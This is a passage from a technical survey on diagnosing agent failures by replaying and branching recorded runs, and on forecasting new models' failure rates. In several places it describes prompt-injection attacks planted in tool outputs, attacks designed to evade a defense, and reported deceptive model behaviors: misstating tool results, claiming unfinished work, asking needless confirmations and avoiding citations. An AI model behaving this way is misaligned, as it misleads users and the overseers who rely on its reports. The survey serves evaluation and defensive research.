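The two lookups appear as important as the refund decision only because redrawing them gives the agent another chance at step 3. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here the rule selects step 3, after which the refund has been paid.

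The rule finds the last step at which the run could still be corrected, which may not be where the problem began. If the agent sometimes noticed its mistake at step 4 and cancelled the payment, the rule would select step 4. The team needs to edit the context to trace the refund to the planted line at step 2. The result also depends on the number of reruns, because a small sample can miss a weak effect at a late step and cause the rule to select an earlier one.

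#### Failures that take two mistakes

Suppose the agent pays a late refund only if it both skips the policy page and relies on the planted line. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the payment, so a test that corrects one at a time attributes the full refund to each mistake and counts it twice.

Shah's tool divides responsibility among the steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. It starts with every step redrawn, then fixes the steps at their recorded actions one at a time and measures how much each raises the chance of a bad outcome. A step's share is the average increase it produces when the steps are fixed in different orders.

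Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total to be shared was 0.91, which implies that each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. With both redrawn, the chance of a bad outcome is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Fixing one raises it to 0.30, and fixing both raises it to 1. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so its exact share is

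½(0.30 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.30) = 0.455

The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one. Redrawing the steps one at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the total. In another artificial model, where only the middle of three steps mattered, the point-of-commitment rule found that step.

These tests show that the calculations recover causes Shah built into very small models, but not how well the tool finds causes in a real agent's run, where nobody knows them in advance. The Shapley calculation also keeps later actions fixed while it redraws earlier ones, which can produce impossible histories. For example, the refund agent might look up a different order at step 1 and still refund order 7315 at step 3.

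### Editing the instructions in real failed runs

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested edits on systems where a lead agent plans the work and instructs others, such as one that browses the web. When a run failed, a language model read the log, divided it into separate attempts at the task, and named a likely mistake in each. It then rewrote the lead agent's plan or one of its instructions to fix that mistake. The researchers restored the run to the point of the edit and continued it three times with the new text.

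| Test set | Attempts edited | Continuations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% |
| Mixed tasks from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% |
| Easier tasks from GAIA | 63 | 27.5% |
| School mathematics from GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% |

The reruns also tested the diagnoses. Ma and colleagues counted a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit at least twice and still made little progress. On the 99 mixed tasks, the reruns confirmed 16.2% of diagnoses, partly confirmed 5.1% and refuted 21.2%. The other 57.6% were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved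 the handling of PDFs, edits could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

Some edits were based on a misreading of the log. When asked about a train timetable, the browsing agent had already opened the right data file, but the diagnosing model reported that it hadn't, and the edit was an instruction to open it. The agent did so and still failed. Ma and colleagues reasonably counted this as a refuted diagnosis, though a careful reader of the log could have refuted it without a rerun.

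The success rates don't show how much the edits helped, because they don't exclude runs that would have succeeded on a second try with the original text. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two others that ask the model to criticize and revise its final answer, and neither fixed any of the 26 failed GAIA runs. But those methods start from the end of the run, so they don't give the agent the same second chance. An edited instruction can also add useful information, in which case the agent may succeed even if the diagnosis was wrong.

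### The original action as a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) deals with both problems. The researchers built a simulated online shop in which agents work out refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records, and collected 62 failed runs. A second model reads each failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The researchers restore the shop to the moment before that action, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent finish five times. As a placebo, they restore the same moment, repeat the agent's original action, and let it finish five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

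The replacement is a single tool call, such as reading a document that the agent skipped. The software removes or shortens any free text in the call so that the diagnosing model can't use it to pass advice to the agent.

Of the thirteen models that made diagnoses, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Anthropic's models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised its setting.

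The placebo mattered even though Canale and Soulis had chosen failures that tended to recur, keeping a run only if the agent succeeded at most once in five restarts from its first irreversible action. When they repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of continuations still succeeded. At the steps Grok chose, the original action succeeded only about 4.5% of the time, so a baseline measured at one step can't be used for another. Canale and Soulis also note that unguided reruns fixed only 6.90% of the failures in the dataset used by *Repair or Resample?*, so Ma and colleagues' results can't be corrected with a rate from another study.

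The comparison has to use the same step because diagnosing models can choose different steps to replace. In one run, the agent had worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries but failed to send a satisfactory email. Most of the diagnosing models replaced the email, and the others replaced earlier steps.

| Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Score |
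|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: a different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: a different email (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The agent recovered in three of five placebo runs, but changing the refund at step 42 prevented that recovery. Without the placebo runs, the change would look useless rather than harmful.

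A high score means that changing a step works, not that the run first went wrong there. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount may rescue the run. Canale and Soulis consider a high score enough for someone who wants a working fix. A team that wants to prevent the mistake from happening again needs to know whether the agent never read the policy or read it and miscalculated.

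They also tested whether models could make these repairs in time. Five models watched runs live and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. Four of these models had also diagnosed the same 62 failures after the runs ended. Three did about equally well at both tasks, but GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 points when diagnosing finished runs to 30.6 when intervening live. A team that uses replay to find a good point to intervene still has to test whether a live monitor can recognize it.

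The results come from a single simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, they found only three that recurred in 210 attempts, and reruns of those three succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

### Comparing decisions with and without a planted instruction

An agent can make the same kind of comparison while it works. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that runs after a tool returns outside text, such as an email, and before the agent acts on it. The defense prompts the model for its next action under different versions of the context, without executing any of those actions.

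In some versions, the system replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the tool's text contains instructions for the agent. The model quotes any instructions it finds, and the system removes them to produce a cleaned version. If the line in the customer's message caused the refund, the proposals would look like this.

| | Message as received | Message after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
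| Agent's real task | Refund | No refund |
| Fixed question instead of the task | Refund | No refund |

The top row is the most informative, because the task stays the same and only the suspicious text changes. If the agent still proposed the refund after reading the cleaned text, the task would probably support the refund. The system raises an alarm when both rows change, and it checks for a gradual shift over several steps. After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned message.

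Zhang and colleagues tested this with three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools. Without a defense, attacks succeeded between 26% and 39% of the time, averaged over three types of attack. With this defense, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, and the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate was 0.39% for each. The system wrongly intervened in 2, 4 and 5 of the 97 ordinary tasks given to each model. On one group of 560 attacked tasks, the agent safely completed 92.3% when it continued with cleaned text, compared with 55.4% when an alarm ended the run.

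The system makes each comparison only once, so it can't separate the effect of the cleaning from a chance change in the model's answer. It also did worse on harder tests. In 96 longer tasks, where planted text had to survive for up to 24 steps, 11 attacks succeeded. Of the 19 attacks that were designed to get around the defense and worked against an unprotected agent, 2 still worked with the defense on. Both gave the agent a false fact, such as the wrong recipient for a message, instead of an instruction. A customer who lied about the delivery date could mislead the refund agent in the same way.

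Making even one comparison at a time raised the average time on ordinary tasks from 17 to 38 seconds and the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0.

### How many reruns, and at which steps

The number of reruns needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. After K reruns, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/K) for a rate near 50%, where chance variation is largest. Comparing an edited context with the original takes more reruns for the same precision, because both rates vary by chance.

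| Margin either way | Reruns to estimate one rate | Reruns to compare two rates, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 96 |
| 10 points | 96 | 384 |
| 5 points | 384 | About 1,540 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reruns. Small samples also need a different calculation, and Shah's tool uses the Wilson interval. For the late-delivery run above, that interval is 57% to 100% for five successes in five reruns and 4% to 62% for one in five. The ranges overlap, so five reruns provide little evidence about one repair. Canale and Soulis can use so few because they average over 62 failures, but their margins are still around 10 points.

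Testing every step takes many more model calls than testing one. The failed runs in the simulated shop averaged 66 steps. If each step takes one model call and each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original run, redrawing all 66 steps 100 times each would take about 220,000 calls.

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, tried to predict which steps are worth rerunning. They built records of agents' work, containing 163,815 events in 37 families, from public sets of questions, summaries and programming tasks. They measured each event's influence with a fixed procedure that removed the event, replayed the rest and recorded how much changed. They then trained a model to pick the most influential events without replay, using 13 features of each event, such as how many other events connect to it and whether it involves a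 tool.

Recall is the share of the most influential events that appear among the model's five picks. A formula that gives each feature a fixed weight reached a recall of 0.73, about the same as choosing the best-connected events. A model that could combine features, so that connections counted for more in some kinds of record than in others, reached 0.93 on families it hadn't seen in training. The largest gain was in programming tasks, where the decisive event was a tool call with few connections.

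In an earlier comparison, Cha and colleagues found that random picks scored 0.45, the last five events scored 0.29, and replaying about 12 candidates per record scored 0.91. The two comparisons don't show that prediction beats replay, because the same method, choosing the best-connected events, scored 0.65 in the earlier one and 0.74 in the later one. The count of zero replays for prediction also leaves out the replays that produced the training data.

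The predictor learned the effects of removing events, so it may miss steps where rewording the prompt would change what the agent does. It also doesn't predict whether a change at a given step would help or harm. The refund team could start with a simpler rule and test only the decisions just before irreversible actions. Runs in the simulated shop had an average of 17 such actions. However the team picks the steps, it should check the most promising result with new reruns, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

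## Replacing the model partway through a recorded run

An agent can switch models during a run. A company can save money by using a router, a program that sends easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The router in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) decides at each step whether to carry out the weak model's proposed action or get one from the strong model. To test a router on recorded runs, a team needs to know what would have happened if another model had taken over partway through.

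### Why stitched logs work for single questions

Researchers usually test routers for single questions by collecting every model's answer to every question once. If the router sends question 12 to the large model, they look up how the large model did on question 12. This works because the question stays the same whichever model the router chooses.

Gonuguntla points out that researchers have applied the same method to agents. They take a recorded run, substitute another model's recorded output at step k, and assume the rest of the run would still have happened. Joining records this way is called log stitching. In the refund run, a stitched log would still show a confirmed payment even if the new model had declined the refund.

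Replay can still be fair over several steps if the system can't change the path. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) compares programs that decide when a question-answering system should stop looking for evidence. For each question, the researchers fixed the order of the evidence in advance and stored the model's answer and confidence at every stage. The programs could stop at different stages but couldn't change the order, so the records covered every stage they could reach. The refund agent chooses its own path, so a recorded run may not cover the steps a replacement model would take.

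A team can avoid the assumption by asking the new model for only one decision, but good single decisions don't guarantee a good run. In a customer-support study Zhang describes, additional training improved four models' replies when each model read the recorded conversation. When the models built on their own earlier replies, with the customer's messages still taken from the record, they completed at most 8 of 77 tasks that needed tools. The test required exact matches with reference tool calls, so it may have rejected some valid solutions.

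### Branching a run between two models

Gonuguntla measured how far runs depart from the log after the model changes. The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. The agent typed shell commands, had at most 50 steps, and finished by submitting a patch, which the benchmark's tests checked.

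1. One model works on the task until the run ends. This is the base run.
2. The software picks two points in the base run, at 30% and 70% of its length.
3. For each point, it starts a fresh container, which is an isolated copy of the task's original environment, and executes the recorded commands again up to that point.
4. It restores the recorded message history, so the next model reads exactly what the first one read.
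5. The other model continues until it submits a patch or the run ends some other way.
6. The software repeats steps 3 to 5 with the original model, which gives a control branch for each swap.

Gonuguntla swapped models in both directions, small to large and large to small, with 30 tasks at a time. One version of the test used tasks of every difficulty, a second used tasks that a person could fix in under 15 minutes, and a third repeated those easy tasks with a reminder about the step limit. The experiment took about 900 runs and produced 717 scorable branches, split almost equally between swaps and controls.

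The software checked the rebuilt containers by comparing the exit code of each repeated command with the recorded one. Only one of 11,702 differed. An exit code shows little more than whether a command reported an error, so this check could miss a difference in the files. But the control branches started from containers rebuilt in the same way, so such a difference should affect both groups.

*StateGuard* (2026) uses the same replay-then-continue method to make training examples for agents that analyze data. It discards any branch whose replayed part doesn't match the original closely enough.

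### What changed after the swap

Gonuguntla used edit distance to compare the commands in each branch with those in the rest of the base run. This is the fewest additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. If the base run continues with "look up, read, refund" and the new model does "look up, read, decline", one command in three differs, so the distance is 33%.

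The last two columns of the table give the share of the base run's later actions that came before the first difference. Before that difference, a replay would still show the new model situations it could have reached itself.

| Swap | Point in the run | Commands changed, swap | Commands changed, control | Difference (95% interval) | Still valid, swap | Still valid, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
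| Small to large | 30% | 94% | 67% | 27 points (19 to 35) | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | 70% | 75% | 49% | 25 points (19 to 32) | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | 30% | 90% | 23% | 66 points (58 to 74) | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | 70% | 61% | 16% | 45 points (37 to 53) | 39% | 86% |

After an early swap, a stitched log would put the new model in the wrong situation for 92% to 97% of the remaining steps. The first command already differed in 74% of early swaps to the large model, compared with 35% of the matching controls, and in 77% of early swaps to the small model, compared with 6% of the matching controls.

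In these figures, any difference in the text of two models' commands counts as a divergence, even if both commands open the same file and the models get the same information. The share of usable situations may therefore be somewhat higher than 3% to 8%. The same rule applied to the controls, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

Late swaps changed less than early ones. By the time of a late swap, the first model had already edited some files, and the second model continued from those edits. Gonuguntla suggests that a router should start hard tasks with the stronger model and switch to the cheaper one late, but presents this as a hypothesis to test with better models.

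In five branches, swapping the model changed whether the agent solved the task, while none of the 359 control branches changed the result. The agent solved one task that the small model never solved after an early swap to the large model. It solved a second task after a swap to the large model at either point, and failed a third after a swap to the small model at either point. If changes were equally likely in both groups, all five would fall among the swaps about 1 time in 32. Since the five changes come from only three tasks, 1 in 8 is a fairer figure, so they are weak evidence by themselves, much weaker than the evidence about commands.

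A bigger model can also do worse when steps are limited. On the set of tasks spanning every difficulty, the large model used all 50 steps without submitting a patch in 24 of 30 base runs, compared with 17 of 30 for the small model. The large model may have explored and checked more, or the limit may have suited it badly. Only one of the three versions of the test showed this difference, so it may not recur.

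### How much changes without a swap

Both models ran at temperature zero. Half of the large model's control branches matched the base run command for command, while more than 90% of the small model's control branches departed from it.

Gonuguntla attributes this to how the software served the models. Both models were compressed to fit on one graphics card, the small one in FP8 format and the large one in AWQ. Batching apparently changed the FP8 model's choices far more often than the AWQ model's. But the models also differ in size, and Gonuguntla didn't run the same model in both formats, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the format.

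An early swap changed 94% of commands in one direction and 90% in the other, which would look about equally disruptive without the controls. Subtracting the changes that occurred with no swap leaves 27 and 66 points. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because the measure can't exceed 100%. When 67% of commands change with no swap, a swap can add at most 33 points.

A team can reduce chance variation by running more control branches. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which branches recorded runs to train coding agents, tested imperfect replay by replacing some replayed outputs with outputs from other reruns. Averaging two branches instead of one recovered about half a percentage point of the agent's success rate. But according to the paper, averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift, such as one caused by a container that is always restored to a slightly wrong state.

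### What stitched logs predicted

Gonuguntla also tested whether stitched logs could predict results even though they predicted the steps incorrectly. Each model had completed its own full run on almost every task, and the stitched prediction for a swap was the result of the second model's run. If the large model had solved a task alone, for example, the prediction was that switching to it would also solve the task.

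| Swap to | Point in the run | Branches | Predictions that agreed | Real successes missed | Successes wrongly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 30% | 88 | 96.6% | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Large model | 70% | 90 | 97.8% | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Small model | 30% | 89 | 100% | None to miss | 0 |
| Small model | 70% | 89 | 100% | None to miss | 0 |

Predictions from the stitched log were correct for 351 of 356 branches. Always predicting failure would have been correct for 353, because these models failed almost every task.

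In only five branches, the swap either succeeded or was predicted to succeed. The stitched log was wrong about all five, predicting failure for the three swaps that succeeded and success for the two that failed. A swap also changed the result in five branches, but only the three successes belong to both groups. The other two were failures after a swap to the small model, which the stitched log predicted correctly.

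Gonuguntla notes that always predicting failure would have got two of the five right. That comparison is slightly biased against the log, since those two cases are in the group only because the log's predictions for them were wrong. Across all 356 branches, where this bias doesn't arise, always predicting failure is still more accurate than the log, but by only two cases.

The predicted patches were also very different from the real ones, with an average similarity between 0.00 and 0.11 on a scale where 1 means identical text. But even when the model stayed the same, the patches from its base run and control branch had an average similarity of only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one. These averages exclude pairs in which neither run produced a patch, because those pairs would count as perfect matches.

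### How far the result reaches

The experiment used one agent program, one benchmark and two small, compressed models from the same family. The models solved between 0% and 3% of the tasks in their base runs. This low success rate matters little for the finding about commands, because a replayed situation is wrong whether or not the agent later succeeds.

It matters much more for the predictions. Two strong models might reach a correct patch by different routes, so a stitched log could get every step wrong and still predict the result well. Five cases from weak models can't settle this. Gonuguntla also didn't test whether stitched logs would lead a team to choose the wrong router, which is the mistake a company would care about most.

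Zhang notes that the experiment covers only model changes, but argues that the same reasoning applies to any component that affects what the agent does next. On this view, a team should run the changed agent live unless it has shown that replay works for that component. A small live test may be enough to show whether a change helps or harms.

### Reweighting the old runs

Statisticians have another way to estimate how a new agent would do from an old agent's records. Importance weighting counts a recorded run more heavily if the new agent would have been more likely to act that way, and less heavily if it would have been less likely. In the notation of the first section, with n recorded runs, the estimate is

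estimated score = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / n

where y is a run's score and w is its weight:

w = [p_new(a₁ | s₁) / p_old(a₁ | s₁)] × [p_new(a₂ | s₂) / p_old(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Each fraction compares the two models' chances of taking the recorded action in the recorded context. The formula omits the tools' behavior because a tool responds to a given action the same way whichever model chose it.

Suppose the log holds 100 runs of one decision each. The old model issued a refund in 80 of them and declined in 20, and the new model would issue a refund 40% of the time. Each refund gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each decline gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The refunds now count as 40 runs and the declines as 60, which matches the new model's 40% refund rate.

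A run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the ratio is 0.8 at each of 50 steps, the weight is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. If it is 1.2 at every step, the weight is about 9,100. A few runs with huge weights then largely determine the estimate.

The loss can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose the old model chose between two options at random at every step, and the new model prefers one of them. The effective number of runs is n divided by the average squared ratio, raised to the number of steps. For a log of 1,000 runs, this gives:

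| New model's chance of its preferred option | Effective runs, 10 steps | Effective runs, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 55% | About 910 | About 610 |
| 60% | About 680 | About 140 |
| 70% | About 230 | Fewer than 1 |

Weighting can therefore work for a slight change or a short run. A late swap also helps, because every step before it has a ratio of exactly 1. If a new model takes over with 15 steps left and the ratio is 0.8 at each step, the run still has a weight of about 0.035.

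But real agents rarely choose between two options at random, so their logs usually lack support for the new model's actions. An agent can write almost any text, so the old model may have had practically no chance of taking the action that the new one prefers. The problem is extreme at temperature zero, where each model always takes its top choice. In Gonuguntla's experiment, at least 98% of early swaps departed from the base run at some point, so almost every recorded run would get a weight of zero.

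The team also needs both models' probabilities for the recorded actions, and these can be hard to obtain even with full access to the models. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. The agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", but that command wasn't available because the agent was already there. The software replaced it with the closest command it could find, "go to cabinet 1". Computing the correct weight would require the total probability of every text that the software would have turned into that command, and nobody can list them all.

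Liu and colleagues tried weighting with approximate probabilities on four sets of agent tasks. The weights of individual runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Some methods combine the weights with a learned prediction of the score to steady the estimate, but one of these gave values as large as 6 × 10²⁰ on a question-answering task scored between 0 and 1.

#### Weighting situations instead of runs

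Another form of weighting avoids the long multiplication by treating each pair of situation and action separately. It divides how often the new agent would meet that pair by how often the log contains it. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) combines this weighting with a small number of new live trials, aimed at pairs that the new agent would often meet but the log rarely contains.

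To choose the trials, they minimize

Ψ = sum of d² / q

where d is the share of time the new agent would spend on each situation and action, and q is that pair's share of the combined data. The best possible value is 1, and their limit on the estimate's squared error grows in proportion to Ψ.

Suppose a new refund model would spend 20% of its time on steps that come after viewing the policy page, but such steps make up only 1% of the log. If we treat all other steps as one group, Ψ is 0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99, or about 4.6. If live trials make up a tenth of the combined data and half of the trial time goes to steps after viewing the policy page, Ψ falls to about 1.4.

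Li, Bi and Ding tested the method on a grid game, a simulated moon landing and records of real driving, and it gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives they tried. In those tests, the actions came from a short list, and the situations either recurred or were similar enough to group. A language model almost never receives the same context twice, so a team would have to decide which contexts count as the same before using this method on the refund agent.

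### Learning to imitate the environment

Liu and colleagues avoid weights by training a separate model on the log to imitate the environment. The new agent runs in this simulation, so it can leave the recorded path without touching a real system. A simulated refund run would continue even if the new model requested a page that the old one had not requested at that point.

Their environment model uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise in small steps until it has a plausible list of 64 numbers, which represents the next web page or tool result. An adapter turns this list into input for the language model under test, which chooses an action. The environment model then produces the next observation. Other components predict the score and when the run should end. Each estimate is the average of 32 simulated runs, or 64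 in one case.

When a model writes an observation token by token, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Producing each observation as a whole avoids this, but mistakes can still build up from one step of the run to the next.

The method also steers the simulated observations towards ones where the new agent's later actions are likely. Liu and colleagues state that, with a perfect environment model, this would reproduce the new agent's runs exactly. That doesn't follow from their formula, which multiplies by the new agent's probabilities but never divides by the old agent's. If the old agent issued refunds 90% of the time and the new one would do so 50% of the time, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 for a refund and 0.1 × 0.5 for a decline, so refunds still make up 90% of the total. A real order system also doesn't adjust its replies to suit the agent. Removing the steering made the rankings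 worse in their tests, so the steering may be useful in practice, but the theory doesn't explain why.

#### Ranking agents that act at random

The tests covered question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping, all in simulated environments. Few agents of different quality were publicly available, so Liu and colleagues made their own by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a trained agent's actions with random ones. They compared the agents' ranking in simulated runs with their ranking in real ones, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

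The correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 across the six comparisons and averaged 0.82. Plain importance weighting averaged −0.61, and a version that rescales the weights averaged 0.48.

This ranking is very easy, though, because agents that act at random more often usually do worse. On the five of six comparisons for which the paper gives real scores, ranking agents by how rarely they act at random would average about 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the learned environment. The researchers noticed the same problem in one of the rival methods, which automatically gave lower scores to more random agents and so reached about 0.9 nearly everywhere. After they corrected it, its average fell to 0.10.

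Five of the comparisons also use only five agents each. In one household comparison, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. In another, the researchers repeated the simulation with five random seeds and got correlations of −0.50, 0.90, 1.00, −0.30 and 0.80.

The estimates themselves were far from the real scores, as this second household comparison shows.

| Share of random actions | Real score | Estimated score |
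|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.792 |
| 25% | 0.139 | 0.789 |
| 50% | 0.056 | 0.789 |
| 75% | 0.028 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.778 |

The fully random agent never succeeded, yet its estimate was almost the same as the best agent's. A shop that accepts a new model only if it makes bad refunds in fewer than 1% of runs couldn't use estimates like these.

#### What the log can teach

A learned environment is limited by the records it is trained on. Liu and colleagues trained each one on between 256 and 744 runs by agents that succeeded 3.5% to 12.5% of the time. The smallest set contained about nine successful runs, so the environment model had few examples of success. To compensate, the researchers counted each success five times in training, which gives successes more influence but adds no new information.

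For most tasks, the environment model also learns only from a list of at most 256 actions that appeared in the log. If the old refund agent never split a payment into three parts, the model has no examples of how the order system would respond. It may still produce a plausible reply, but the team would have no record to check it against. Liu and colleagues didn't test how the results depend on the size or variety of the log, or whether the method works when the new agent's actions fall completely outside it.

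Each new language model needs its own adapter, and fitting one requires access to the model's internal representation of text. A company that rents its model from a provider usually doesn't have that access.

Liu and colleagues suggest using the learned environment to rank candidates, then doing a small number of live runs with the best ones and those hardest to tell apart. A team could check such a ranking by branching runs from its own log. If it had ten candidate models, for example, it could branch a few recorded runs with all ten before relying on the learned environment to reject seven.

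## Predicting a new model's failure rates from replayed conversations

If a new model writes only one reply to each recorded conversation, it can't drift from the log as the models in Gonuguntla's experiment did. The team learns less about any single conversation, but it can replay hundreds of thousands of them and count how often the new model does something wrong. OpenAI uses this kind of resampling, which it calls deployment simulation, to forecast a model's failure rates before releasing it.

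Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain the method and compare its forecasts with how the released models behaved. They work at OpenAI and used private conversations, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main comparison.

### From hard prompts to ordinary conversations

OpenAI already tested new models on its Production Benchmarks, which consist of difficult real conversations where existing models gave poor answers. It introduced them because its older tests had become too easy to show much more progress. OpenAI warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks don't represent average use. A model that fails on 20% of these prompts might fail in one of every thousand replies to users, or one in a million.

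Estimating that rate requires ordinary conversations. In December 2025, Williams and two colleagues published a post on production evaluations, the predecessor of deployment simulation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, this earlier research could predict whether a failure would become much more common. The research also reported two deceptive behaviors in GPT-5.1, which asked for unnecessary confirmations and used a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

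OpenAI ran a similar check for deception on GPT-5.2. In March 2026, it piloted a version for GPT-5.4 that also covered disallowed content, such as harassment. GPT-5.4 rewrote the last reply in a sample of GPT-5.2's conversations, and OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real violation rate to be lower because the live product has other safeguards, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000. The two figures may not be fully comparable because OpenAI had changed its pipeline in the meantime.

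### The five steps

1. Sample prefixes. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. Generate the next reply. The candidate model answers each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Look for new failures. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the team's list.
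4. Freeze the graders and estimate the rates. The team adds any new failures to the list and fixes the instructions that a grading model will follow for each one. If the grader then finds 24 cases in 200,000 replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. Check the forecast after release. The same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the rates.

Freezing the graders prevents changes in the grading instructions from causing a difference between the forecast and the real rate. The graders can still be wrong. For example, a grader that misses half of all lies will do so in both samples.

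In the paper's notation, X → Y means that model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore 5.4 → 5.2, and it uses

rate in 5.4 → 5.2 ≈ rate in GPT-5.4's real conversations

The prediction holds if users bring the new model the same mix of conversations and the model behaves in the replay as it does in the product. The replay covers only one reply, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

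### Predicting which failures will increase

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

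The study tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover disallowed content, and most of the other nine cover deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation. For those nine categories, it also read the candidate's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

The hard prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across three changes of model, that gives 27 cases for comparing the two methods.

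| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Across all categories, including those the hard prompts don't cover, the simulation's predictions were correct in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

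The two methods disagree on only five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right on all five. Three of the five concern extremism and two concern help with violent crimes, so the simulation's advantage depends on just two categories. No model failed any of the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change each time, which the paper counts as a miss.

Before release, a team doesn't know the real rates, so it can identify large changes only from the simulation's predictions. By the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation predicted a large change 12 times and got the direction right in 10. In one of those 10, it predicted that self-harm failures would fall by more than four-fifths, but they fell by about a tenth.

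### Assuming that nothing changes

It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one did. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but overall it didn't.

They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample, and K is the number that failed. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

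The table shows four categories where the simulation predicted better than the old rate, followed by four where it predicted worse. All figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
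| Help with violent crimes | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
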